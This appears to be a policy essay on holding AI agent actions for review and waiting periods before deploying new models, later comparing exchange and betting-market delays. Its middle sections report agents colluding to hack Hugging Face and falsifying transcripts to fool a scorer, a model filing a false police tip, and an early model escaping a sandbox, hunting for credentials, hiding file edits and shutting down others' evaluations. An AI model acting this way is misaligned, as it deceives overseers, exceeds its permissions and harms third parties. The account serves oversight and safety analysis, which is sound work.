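Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each agent has three actions held every hour, and a reviewer needs four minutes for each. That makes 600 reviews an hour, or 2,400 minutes of work, so 40 people must review continuously. In general, N agents with h held actions an hour and m minutes per review need

Nhm / 60

reviewers at any moment. If the agents work day and night, the 40 places require 6,720 hours of work a week, which is 168 people working 40 hours each, with no allowance for breaks or holidays.

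If the company has only 30 people on duty, they can review 450 actions an hour, and the queue grows by 150 an hour. Under silent consent, the wait for review soon exceeds the delay window, and after that about 150 actions an hour run unread. Under an approval gate, nothing runs unread, but agents that need an answer before they can continue slow down to match the reviewers. If all their work depended on the held actions, they would run at about three-quarters of normal speed.

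The company could cut each review to one minute and manage with ten people, but reviewers who see hundreds of requests already tend to approve them without much thought. A better way to save is to send people fewer actions to review.

| Arrangement | Actions that reach people each hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People review every held action | 600 | 40 |
| The company holds only a tenth as many actions | 60 | 4 |
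| Software clears 95 per cent of held actions | 30 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | One person for 12 minutes |

Holding fewer actions for review works if the rule still covers the dangerous ones. The company can use its records to find kinds of action that reviewers have never refused, but a reviewer who approves everything will also leave a record with no refusals.

Software may stop more harmful actions than human reviewers would. At 600 an hour, the company holds 14,400 actions a day. If one in 1,000 is harmful, that is about 14 a day. At the rates in Anthropic's test with swapped commands, people would stop about two of the 14 and an automatic checker would stop about 13. But software may do worse with a payment that looks normal and goes to the wrong company. If the agent and the checker run on the same AI model, they may also make the same mistake.

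AWS suggests letting software remove clear violations so that people see only the ambiguous cases. These will probably take longer than four minutes each to review. If 30 remain each hour and each takes 12 minutes, the company needs six reviewers rather than two.

Software can also block an action first and leave the review for afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors models for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the program flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other actions go ahead without delay, and the person can take as long as necessary to review the flagged one because the task has already stopped.

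### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The timeline comes from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

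| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 July, evening | An agent posted the first message. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand |
| Friday 10 July, morning | An agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them |
| Friday 10 July, rest of the day | Agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private data |
| Saturday 11 July, early morning | An agent found a weakness, and hundreds of others soon joined the attack |
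| Saturday 11 July, afternoon | Agents gained the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| Monday 13 July | Activity on the message board fell sharply towards the end of the day |

In Schwartau's terms, OpenAI had almost three days between the first message and the break-in to detect the problem and react. The first evening's messages alone showed that the agents were no longer isolated, so a reviewer did not need to understand the attack or read all of the more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged by 13 July. An automatic alert on Wednesday night would have left all of Thursday and Friday to stop the test.

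A queue of held actions might not have produced that alert. The agents passed their messages through an internal store of software packages, which they had ordinary reasons to use, so a rule that sorted actions by stakes would probably have let the traffic through. The attempts on Friday to open accounts would have been much easier to flag as risky. If a gateway had held them, a reviewer would have had about a day's warning of the break-in. But a gateway can hold only the actions that pass through it, and the agents were reaching the internet through a customer's system.

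Stopping one agent would not have been enough either, because more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Whoever received the alert would have needed the power to stop the whole test.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they expected an automatic scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. These were meant to fool the scorer, but they would also have misled a human reviewer who relied on the same records. A gateway should therefore show the reviewer the command it is about to run, taken from the gateway's own records rather than the agent's account. Reviewers may also have less reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models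 increasingly solve hard problems without writing out how they did it.

### A false tip to the police

On Saturday 18 July, a week after the break-in, a much smaller mistake went unnoticed for far longer. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks to do on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page had a form for tips from the public about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the form as though it were a possible witness and sent it to the police.

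The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). If a gateway had used the same list to decide what to hold, it would probably have let the tip through. A rule that held anything sent to an outside website, unless the company had already approved that kind of message, would have held the tip for review.

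The reviewer's job would then have been easy, because the tip mentioned someone "matching the description" when the page contained no description. Anyone who knew the sender was a program would also have known that it had not witnessed anything.

The type of hold would have mattered, though. The model sent the tip at about 11:30 at night, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Under silent consent with a 24-hour window, it would have gone to the police late on Sunday, before anyone was back in the office. An approval gate would have held it until Monday, and the delay would have done almost no harm because nobody needed the test result that weekend.

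Anthropic kept a record of the submission but did not find it until 28 September, 72 days after the submission. The police learned of the tip only when the company told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Reviewing the logs the next morning would not have stopped the tip, but it would have let the company warn the police within a day or two.

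Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But the company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

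## Waiting periods before a new AI model is put to use

In February 2026 Anthropic kept its staff from using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours while a team checked it. The model had done so well during training that the company worried about what it might do inside Anthropic's computer systems.

Anthropic previously let staff use a new version as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. Its *System Card* (2026), published with the model, explains why this changed. Early versions could go straight into coding tools that run many commands without human approval. This could let a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, act against the company from the inside.

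### Twenty-four hours of checks

During the hold, only a small testing group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks at the same time, including these:

| Check | Purpose |
|---|---|
| An automated auditor put the model through a large number of test situations | To look for bad behaviour, including in a version altered so that it was less aware of being tested |
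| The model worked through a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents | To see how it handled ordinary work |
| Security specialists tried to make it steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys | To see whether it would give in under pressure |
| Tests of whether it could evade safeguards or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills | To find out whether other results could be trusted |

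The team combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. The block did not lift automatically after 24 hours, so the hold was an approval gate.

The team found no sign that the model had harmful goals of its own and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, and once told a user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong.

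### What the checks missed

Staff began using the model on 24 February. The most worrying behaviour emerged only then, while Anthropic was monitoring how they used it.

In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model gained access to the wider internet and emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

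Other incidents happened during ordinary work. The model searched computer memory for login details that Anthropic had chosen not to give it. After finding a way to edit files without permission, it made sure the changes would not appear in the files' history. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and changed the model's training in response. It concluded that the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks rather than pursuing a hidden goal. The company also admitted that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them.

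Some of this behaviour was too rare for a day of testing to find reliably. Anthropic saw the model break a rule and then try to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Its automatic monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

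| Sessions examined | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour can be more likely to reveal it than ordinary work is, because they give the model more opportunities to misbehave. But Anthropic's automated auditor has trouble simulating the very long sessions in which the worst incidents occurred. Because only a few testers had access to the model, it was also used for fewer kinds of work. The team had only a day, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

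A longer hold would have helped with the last of these problems, but not necessarily with the other two. Anthropic published its report on 7 April, so the incidents in it were found within six weeks of wider use. The same small group might still have missed them if it had spent those six weeks testing.

Anthropic said it would repeat the check for future models, rehearse it on earlier versions and run more of the tests inside the tools its staff use. The check seems to have become routine, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the "pre-internal-deployment review process". In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was less certain after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

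### From one day to 60

A model that passes its safety checks can still help build a stronger one. AI companies already use their models to write code and make their chips work more efficiently. In the extreme form of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each model would build its successor without people taking part or understanding what it did.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a US law, one of which is a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

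The other principles cover risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of AI capability, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that safety and security staff can still use the model, and notes that Amodei presents the company's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

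The February hold kept the model out of agentic tools for any purpose. The 14-day wait restricts only one kind of work, so it slows research but gives little protection against a model that misbehaves while helping the security team. Anthropic would need both measures to guard against both dangers.

The company also postponed pretraining its next model, from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff have already moved from capability research to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Amodei says they have found and fixed over 18,000 security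 problems in the company's systems.

Amodei said that no incident had caused the postponement and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied by January. In September, by contrast, OpenAI put off training its most powerful models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

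### How a wait slows the loop

METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A better model makes researchers faster, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds them up again.

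A waiting period weakens this loop without stopping research, because researchers keep using their current model. Suppose the next model would take them 360 days to develop without AI help. Their current model makes them twice as fast, and a newly trained one would make them three times as fast. If they switch immediately, the work takes 120 days.

If developers wait 60 days before using a new model, they do 120 days' worth of work on the next model during the wait, using the old one. The remaining 240 days' worth takes 80 days with the new model, so the whole job takes 140 days. It would have taken 120 days without the wait, so the wait delays the next model by only 20 days.

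In general, if the old model multiplies the researchers' speed by s and the new one by S, a wait of N days adds

N(1 − s/S)

days, provided that the wait ends before the next model is finished. With the old model at twice normal speed, the result depends on how much better the new one is:

| Speed with the new model | Time to the next model with no wait | With a 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
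| 2.2 times normal | 164 days | 169 days | 5 days |
| 3 times normal | 120 days | 140 days | 20 days |
| 10 times normal | 36 days | 84 days | 48 days |

A waiting period matters most after a big improvement, which is also when a company has the least experience of how its new model behaves, and makes little difference after a small one. The delays add up if every new model has to wait.

### A delay of 126 days

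In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the total delay using a computer model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The computer model simulates how progress might speed up as AI takes over more AI research. In their simulations, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is this small because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

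The day before, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) had given the forecasting group's own estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

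The two sets of estimates agree well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland gives medians and stresses that the possible results vary widely around them.

In his figures, Lifland also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If companies could use minor upgrades immediately, their researchers would be less far behind and the delay would probably be shorter.

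The result also depends on how quickly AI speeds up research, which is hard to measure. One of the forecasting group's methods, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), starts from how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. The group subtracts 1 from that multiple, estimates how long the remainder takes to double, and projects it forward. If engineers now work at 1.5 times their normal speed, the remainder is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, and they work at three times normal speed. Any error in the doubling time affects the forecast more with each doubling.

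The group's forecasts have moved by much more than the extra 126 days it is estimating. In August, its most bullish member gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do all AI research before 2029. By November, after METR published its estimate, everyone who wrote the group's update thought this would probably happen in 2027. The wait would still add time whichever date is right.

Postponing pretraining slows progress even less. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that such a delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, and the later training run benefits from what they have learned. The six weeks may still have been worthwhile because staff fixed security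 problems in that time.

### Whether the waits are long enough

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies the 14 days by six, his guess at how many generations of models remain before a company can no longer control them, and gets 84 days. He calls this optimistic, partly because it assumes no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure for the same policy is less than half as long because they assume research continues.

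Häggström compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After seeing the 14-day waiting period, he changed the slower speed to 85, and he thinks the company should stop.

Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals would not gain that much time, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland thinks many years are needed, and wants a longer wait as well as limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research. The AI Futures Project has also suggested allowing only AIs trained at least nine months earlier to help with such research.

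Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a small first step that may grow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between 14 and 60 days to investor pressure to keep releasing models. Whether a company can wait alone depends on its competition. Lifland considers even 14 days "non-negligible" if a company applies it throughout, and sees value in practising. A trial should at least show which teams depend on the newest model and how hard it is to keep them from using it.

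### Checking that a company has waited

Nobody outside a company can see which model its researchers are using. A rule requiring a waiting period must also define when training ends, since a company can keep adjusting a model indefinitely.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the company send an auditor a hash, or fingerprint, of the model's weights so that the start of the wait can be checked. The company could then use those weights only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at ten days and perhaps rise to 90. As with Compound's timelock, the hash would stop the company from testing one version and deploying another.

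The hash proves which weights the company filed and when, but not that nobody used them early. To check that, the auditor needs the company's records of what ran on its computers, or staff on site. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei's proposed law would require evaluators with roughly an employee's access.

Even an evaluator on site would find some cases hard to classify under Anthropic's version of the wait. Suppose the new model rewrites a program that monitors training runs for security problems, and the new program also makes those runs faster. The work counts as security, but it also helps build the next model. annawang's version avoids most disputes over such cases by banning all use except safety testing, though it delays a larger amount of useful work.

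A company might also try to stay below the rule's threshold. Suppose the rule covers a model that scores at least ten points higher than its predecessor on some test. A company that improved by four points at a time would never have to wait. annawang would instead compare each model with the last one to complete a wait, so the third four-point improvement, 12 points in total, would trigger the rule.

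Repairing a fault changes the model's weights. If the wait then starts again, a company whose testers find a minor fault on the ninth day of a ten-day wait has a reason to leave it alone. annawang allows an override only in emergencies. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

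The proposal lets a company train its next model during the wait. Banning this would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Better methods would also accumulate unused during the pause, so the next model could be a more sudden improvement.

### Who would lose most

A wait could protect the companies that are already ahead. A leading company has a strong model in use and may improve it in small steps, so it would lose little by waiting. A newcomer's first strong model might make its researchers three times as fast, up from 1.2 times with its old model. By the formula, a 60-day wait would set the newcomer back 36 days, compared with about five for a leader whose researchers go from 2 to 2.2 times as fast. The cost of tests and auditors would also be a greater burden on a smaller company.

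Amodei's framework avoids part of this problem because, as Parekh describes it, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A newcomer would face no wait until it came close to the leaders, and the wait is meant to slow a sudden jump past them. The rules could even favour challengers, who would gain on a leader while it waited. The tests and audits give large companies a more lasting advantage, though they cost little compared with training a frontier model.

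### What to do with the days

If a wait delays superintelligence by only a few months, much of its value depends on the checks people do in the meantime. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that tests resembling real work would add more than extra days of the same tests. annawang expects stronger models to develop faults that are harder to find quickly, such as those that appear only over long tasks or when many agents work together. That is the reason for letting the wait get longer over time.

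Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's scoring, Claude Opus 5 treated the audit as a test and let that affect a real choice in 32 per cent of audit transcripts. The figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 was 43 per cent. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of whether this made the models behave better or worse. If it made them behave better, a clean result from two weeks of audits would be less reassuring than it looks.

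Monitored use avoids some of this, because the work is real, but it exposes the company to the behaviour it is looking for. Under annawang's strict rule, nobody would see the model do ordinary work until the wait was over. The 14-day trial allows a compromise in which a few teams use the model under close monitoring, more join each day if nothing goes wrong, and the researchers building its successor come last. Staff would have to review the records as they came in, and someone would need the authority to withdraw the model, even on the thirteenth day.

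## Whether competition removes deliberate delays

A firm that slows itself down may lose business to one that doesn't when customers can go elsewhere. Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, so a rival can start using each new model immediately. Exchanges, banks and shops face similar pressure.

### Two firms and a wait

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each decides whether to hold its riskier actions for a safety check. The table gives their profits on an arbitrary scale.

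| | Firm B waits | Firm B skips the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Firm A skips the wait | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by skipping. A gets more by skipping in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore skip and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

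Now suppose a firm pays a penalty f whenever it skips the delay. Skipping then brings 4 − f against a rival that waits, and 1 − f against one that skips. Waiting is better in both cases if f is more than 1. With a penalty of 0.5, skipping is still better. A firm will also discount the penalty by its chance of being caught, so if inspectors catch one skip in four, f has to be more than 4.

Customers can have the same effect as a penalty by paying a firm extra to wait. If they pay b extra, the firm will wait as long as b + f is more than 1.

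A penalty that applies only to A makes A wait while B keeps skipping the delay. A then gets 0 and B gets 4. Without the penalty A would get 1, so A has good reason to lobby against it.

Firms that meet again and again may not need a regulator. Suppose each waits until the other skips, and then both skip for ever. A firm that skips gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while a firm that keeps waiting gets 3 every time. If a point in the next round is worth δ points now, waiting is at least as good when

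3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. The firms have to care about the next round at least a third as much as this one. If it takes the rival an extra round to notice, the cheat collects 4 twice and δ must be at least 0.58. Secrecy makes it harder for firms to keep an agreement even when they are patient.

### What the speed race costs

The stock market is a good place to test this, because traders there spend heavily on speed and a delay could make much of that spending pointless. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured the race for speed using the London Stock Exchange's message records for nine weeks in autumn 2015. These records include the orders that arrived too late to win a race, which ordinary market data leave out.

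Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but about 22 per cent of all trading took place in races, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

The winners' profits came to about 53p for every £10,000 traded outside races. Investors were paying just over £3 per £10,000 in spreads, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17 per cent. Applying the same rate to stock markets worldwide gives roughly $5 billion a year, which appears to be the estimate that the Eleventh Circuit cited in its ruling on IEX's options exchange. The worldwide figure assumes that other markets resemble one British exchange in 2015. The British figures are more reliable, though they depend on how close together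 two orders must arrive to count as a race. With the widest definition, races made up 44 per cent of trading.

### Why exchanges that sell speed keep the race going

US exchanges earn only about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade. They earn much more from selling fast data feeds and renting traders space for computers next to the exchange's. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) estimates that these services brought in $675 million to $790 million in 2015, and perhaps $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022. Only Nasdaq can sell a spot beside Nasdaq's computers, so no rival can undercut it.

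An exchange could end the race on its own market by collecting all the orders that arrive within a tiny interval and processing them together, or by adding a speed bump that lets market makers cancel without waiting. In Budish and colleagues' model, the first exchange to make either change does very well because market makers there no longer lose money to faster traders. They offer better prices, which attract investors, and the exchange can charge a fee for the improvement.

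This is the reverse of the two-firm game, in which a firm that waits alone gets nothing. But once the other exchanges copy the change, competition pushes fees back down to zero and no exchange can sell speed. Every exchange ends up worse off than before, so exchanges that foresee this may prefer to leave the speed race in place. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but here the exchanges' cooperation hurts investors.

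Whether reform pays for an exchange depends heavily on how long its head start lasts. In the model, with three equal exchanges and six fast trading firms, the exchanges together can capture less than 30 per cent of the race's profits, so each gets under 10 per cent. A lone reformer would collect more than 83 per cent until another exchange copied it, and nothing after that. If income a year away is worth 5 per cent less than income today, a head start of two and a half years would be enough to make the reform pay. NYSE copied IEX's delay 13 months after IEX won its licence, which might be too short a lead.

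Budish and colleagues conclude that regulators could bring about the change without ordering every exchange to make it. They could temporarily ban others from copying the first exchange to change, or make it cheaper for a new exchange to enter, since a new exchange has no income from selling speed to lose.

IEX, a newcomer, did not take over the market as the model predicts it would. This is only a partial test of the model, because until 2020 IEX protected pegged orders but left its publicly displayed quotes exposed to faster traders. A delay also doesn't necessarily reduce the income from speed. *Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) presents a model in which traders may want to buy more speed as the delay gets longer.

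### NYSE American

NYSE fought IEX's application for a licence. NYSE's general counsel told the SEC that IEX's delay was inconsistent with market rules and gave IEX's own order router an unfair advantage, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*. After IEX won, NYSE proposed the same 350-microsecond delay for NYSE American, its exchange for smaller companies. The Chicago Stock Exchange applied to delay orders that take existing quotes, and Nasdaq planned to give priority to orders that stay in place for at least a second. An analyst quoted in Markets Media's *Exchange Speed Bumps* (2017) doubted that these changes would move much trading between exchanges.

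NYSE American introduced its delay on 24 July 2017 and applied to remove it in November 2019. Its application, which the SEC published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE American LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2019), compares trading in the exchange's listed companies before and after the delay began.

| | Before the delay (first half of 2017) | With the delay (to autumn 2019) |
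|---|---|---|
| Average spread | 2.08 per cent | 2.92 per cent |
| Shares on offer at the best price | 2,762 | 1,197 |
| Exchange's share of trading | 12.1 per cent | 11.5 per cent |

The delay had not made any company interested in listing on the exchange, and traders had not sent more orders. The exchange concluded that its customers did not want the delay.

The wider spreads are weaker evidence against the delay than they seem, because in 2017 the exchange also replaced floor-based trading with a fully automatic system. When NYSE (2019) announced the end of the delay, it said it would also bring back human market makers because shares traded better with them. Losing the market makers could explain some or all of the increase in spreads. The exchange's failure to attract business is stronger evidence against the delay, though the fall in market share was small. Traders who disliked the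 delay could buy the same shares elsewhere, and apparently few traders liked it enough to move their trading to the exchange.

### IEX in 2026

IEX kept its delay and grew, though slowly. In July 2017 it accounted for about 0.6 per cent of displayed quotes, according to Markets Media's *NYSE American Debuts Speed Bump* (2017). By December 2025 it had 6 per cent of trading on US exchanges, its president said in Markets Media's *Outlook 2026* (2025). IEX reports a share of 8.6 per cent for the third quarter of 2026. Its share was 4.3 per cent when off-exchange trading, which makes up slightly more than half of US share trading, is included. Its share is higher in large companies, at 13.5 per cent of exchange trading in S&P 500 shares during regular hours.

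In 2024 IEX increased its payments to traders who post public quotes, although in 2017 an IEX spokesperson had suggested that NYSE could improve the markets by getting rid of such payments. IEX also improved the program that forecasts price changes (IEX, 2024). Its displayed trading has since grown more than fivefold. The delay can't explain all of this growth, since it had been in place for years.

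IEX's voluntary delay has lasted ten years in a very competitive market, but IEX has a small share of that market and needed ordinary commercial incentives as well. The delay was the main thing that set IEX apart, while NYSE American was one of several exchanges in a group that earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year from selling speed.

### Betfair's few seconds

Betfair runs a betting exchange, where customers bet against each other instead of against a bookmaker. One customer offers odds and another accepts them. During a match, Betfair holds each new bet before trying to pair it with an opposing one. The delay is usually one to nine seconds, according to a Betfair explanation quoted in *Why is there a delay when placing bets?*, a help page from the betting software company Bet Angel.

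Suppose a customer has offered odds on a goalless match, and one side scores. A spectator in the stadium bets at the old odds one second after the goal. The customer sees the goal on television three seconds after it is scored and cancels the offer at five seconds. Without a delay, the spectator's bet would go through four seconds before the cancellation. With a five-second delay, the bet would not be processed until six seconds after the goal, when the offer would already be gone.

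Courtsiding is betting on what you have seen in the stadium before it appears on television. Britain's Gambling Commission doesn't consider it cheating under the Gambling Act (*In-play or in-running betting*, 2016), so people who offer odds can't rely on the law to protect them. Programs that automatically look for out-of-date odds and bet on them also threaten these people.

People who offer odds want the delay because it gives them time to cancel. Betfair wants it because it earns commission on winnings, which depends on people being willing to offer odds. Even customers who only accept odds may gain, since others will offer better ones if they are less afraid of losing to someone in the stadium. The delay mainly hurts spectators and programs that bet on old prices, and customers in a hurry. The Gambling Commission explains that bookmakers use a delay to protect their own prices, while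 exchanges use one to protect their customers.

Brown and Yang (2015), in *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality*, studied what happened when Betfair lengthened its delay. The gap between the odds on each side narrowed, more money was on offer, and customers placed more bets, so Betfair had no reason to drop the longer delay.

Smarkets, a rival betting exchange, found a way to reduce the delay. SBC News' *Smarkets rolls out “Instant Match” feature following successful BETA* (2015) reports that the exchange would match most in-play bets immediately. It kept an eight-second wait for bets placed in "danger periods", and cancelled those bets if there was a goal or a red card before the wait ended. This removed nearly all of the waiting that customers disliked, but kept the delay for the moments when people needed it.

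Newer markets have been adding delays, including prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Crypto.com holds its customers' sports bets for three seconds but exempts market makers, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). Polymarket announced that from June 2026 nobody could cancel an order during the 250-millisecond delay on its crypto and finance markets (*Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming*, 2026). Before that, a program could send an order, watch the price during the delay, and cancel if the price moved the wrong way.

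### Laws that shorten waits and laws that lengthen them

Governments sometimes remove a wait for everyone at once. When shares are sold, the shares and the money change hands some time after the trade, at settlement. US markets cut that gap from two business days to one in May 2024, and the EU and Britain plan to do the same in October 2027. A shorter gap leaves less time for one side to go bust while it owes the other, so brokers can set aside less money as security. It also leaves less time to catch a mistaken trade. The gap originally existed for paperwork, but staff had come to use it as a safeguard.

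The EU has gone much further with payments. Banks in the euro area must deliver an instant payment within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. They have had to accept these payments since January 2025 and to offer them since October 2025, and they may not charge more than for an ordinary transfer. Ten seconds is long enough for software to check a payment but too short for anyone to phone the customer. The EU therefore moved a check to before the customer orders the payment, when the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch. Customers can also limit how much they send by instant payment.

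Britain changed its law in the other direction in October 2024, giving banks up to four business days to investigate a suspicious payment. The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because British banks still send nearly all payments within seconds. India's proposed one-hour wait would depart further from instant payment, because it would cover every large first payment to a payee.

Law also gave British banks a reason to hold payments, even though doing so annoys some customers, who can move to a competitor. Every bank had to refund most scam victims, so skipping the wait could cost any bank money.

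### When a delay survives

| Delay | Do the people who wait gain from it? | Does a rule bind every rival? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betfair's delay on in-play bets | Yes, when they offer odds | No | Betfair kept it, and a rival kept a narrower version |
| Waits before installing new software packages | Yes, they avoid most short-lived malware | No | More tools are adding them |
| US market-wide trading halts | Probably, on rare days | Yes | Still in force |
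| Ontario's pharmacy safes | Yes, staff face fewer robberies | Yes | In force, though some pharmacies broke the rule |
| NYSE American's speed bump | Too few did | No | Dropped after about two years |

A delay can survive competition without a rule if the people who wait benefit from it and know that they do. If someone else benefits, the delay usually survives only if a rule binds every competitor. How well the rule works depends on how likely inspectors are to catch firms that break it. Violations can be hard to spot in Ontario's pharmacies, for example, because a safe with a two-minute timer looks just like one with a five-minute timer.

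A delay that burdens its users only slightly is easier to preserve, because a modest reward or penalty is then enough to keep it in place. But a small burden isn't sufficient by itself. NYSE American's 350-microsecond delay hardly burdened its customers, yet the exchange dropped it because too few people benefited.

### AI agents as products

Much like Betfair's customers, a company that buys an AI agent to pay its invoices bears both the wait when the agent stops for approval and the loss if the agent pays the wrong supplier. Holding a £40,000 payment for an hour costs little, and the finance manager responsible for the money will probably insist on it. We expect such delays to survive competition between sellers of agents.

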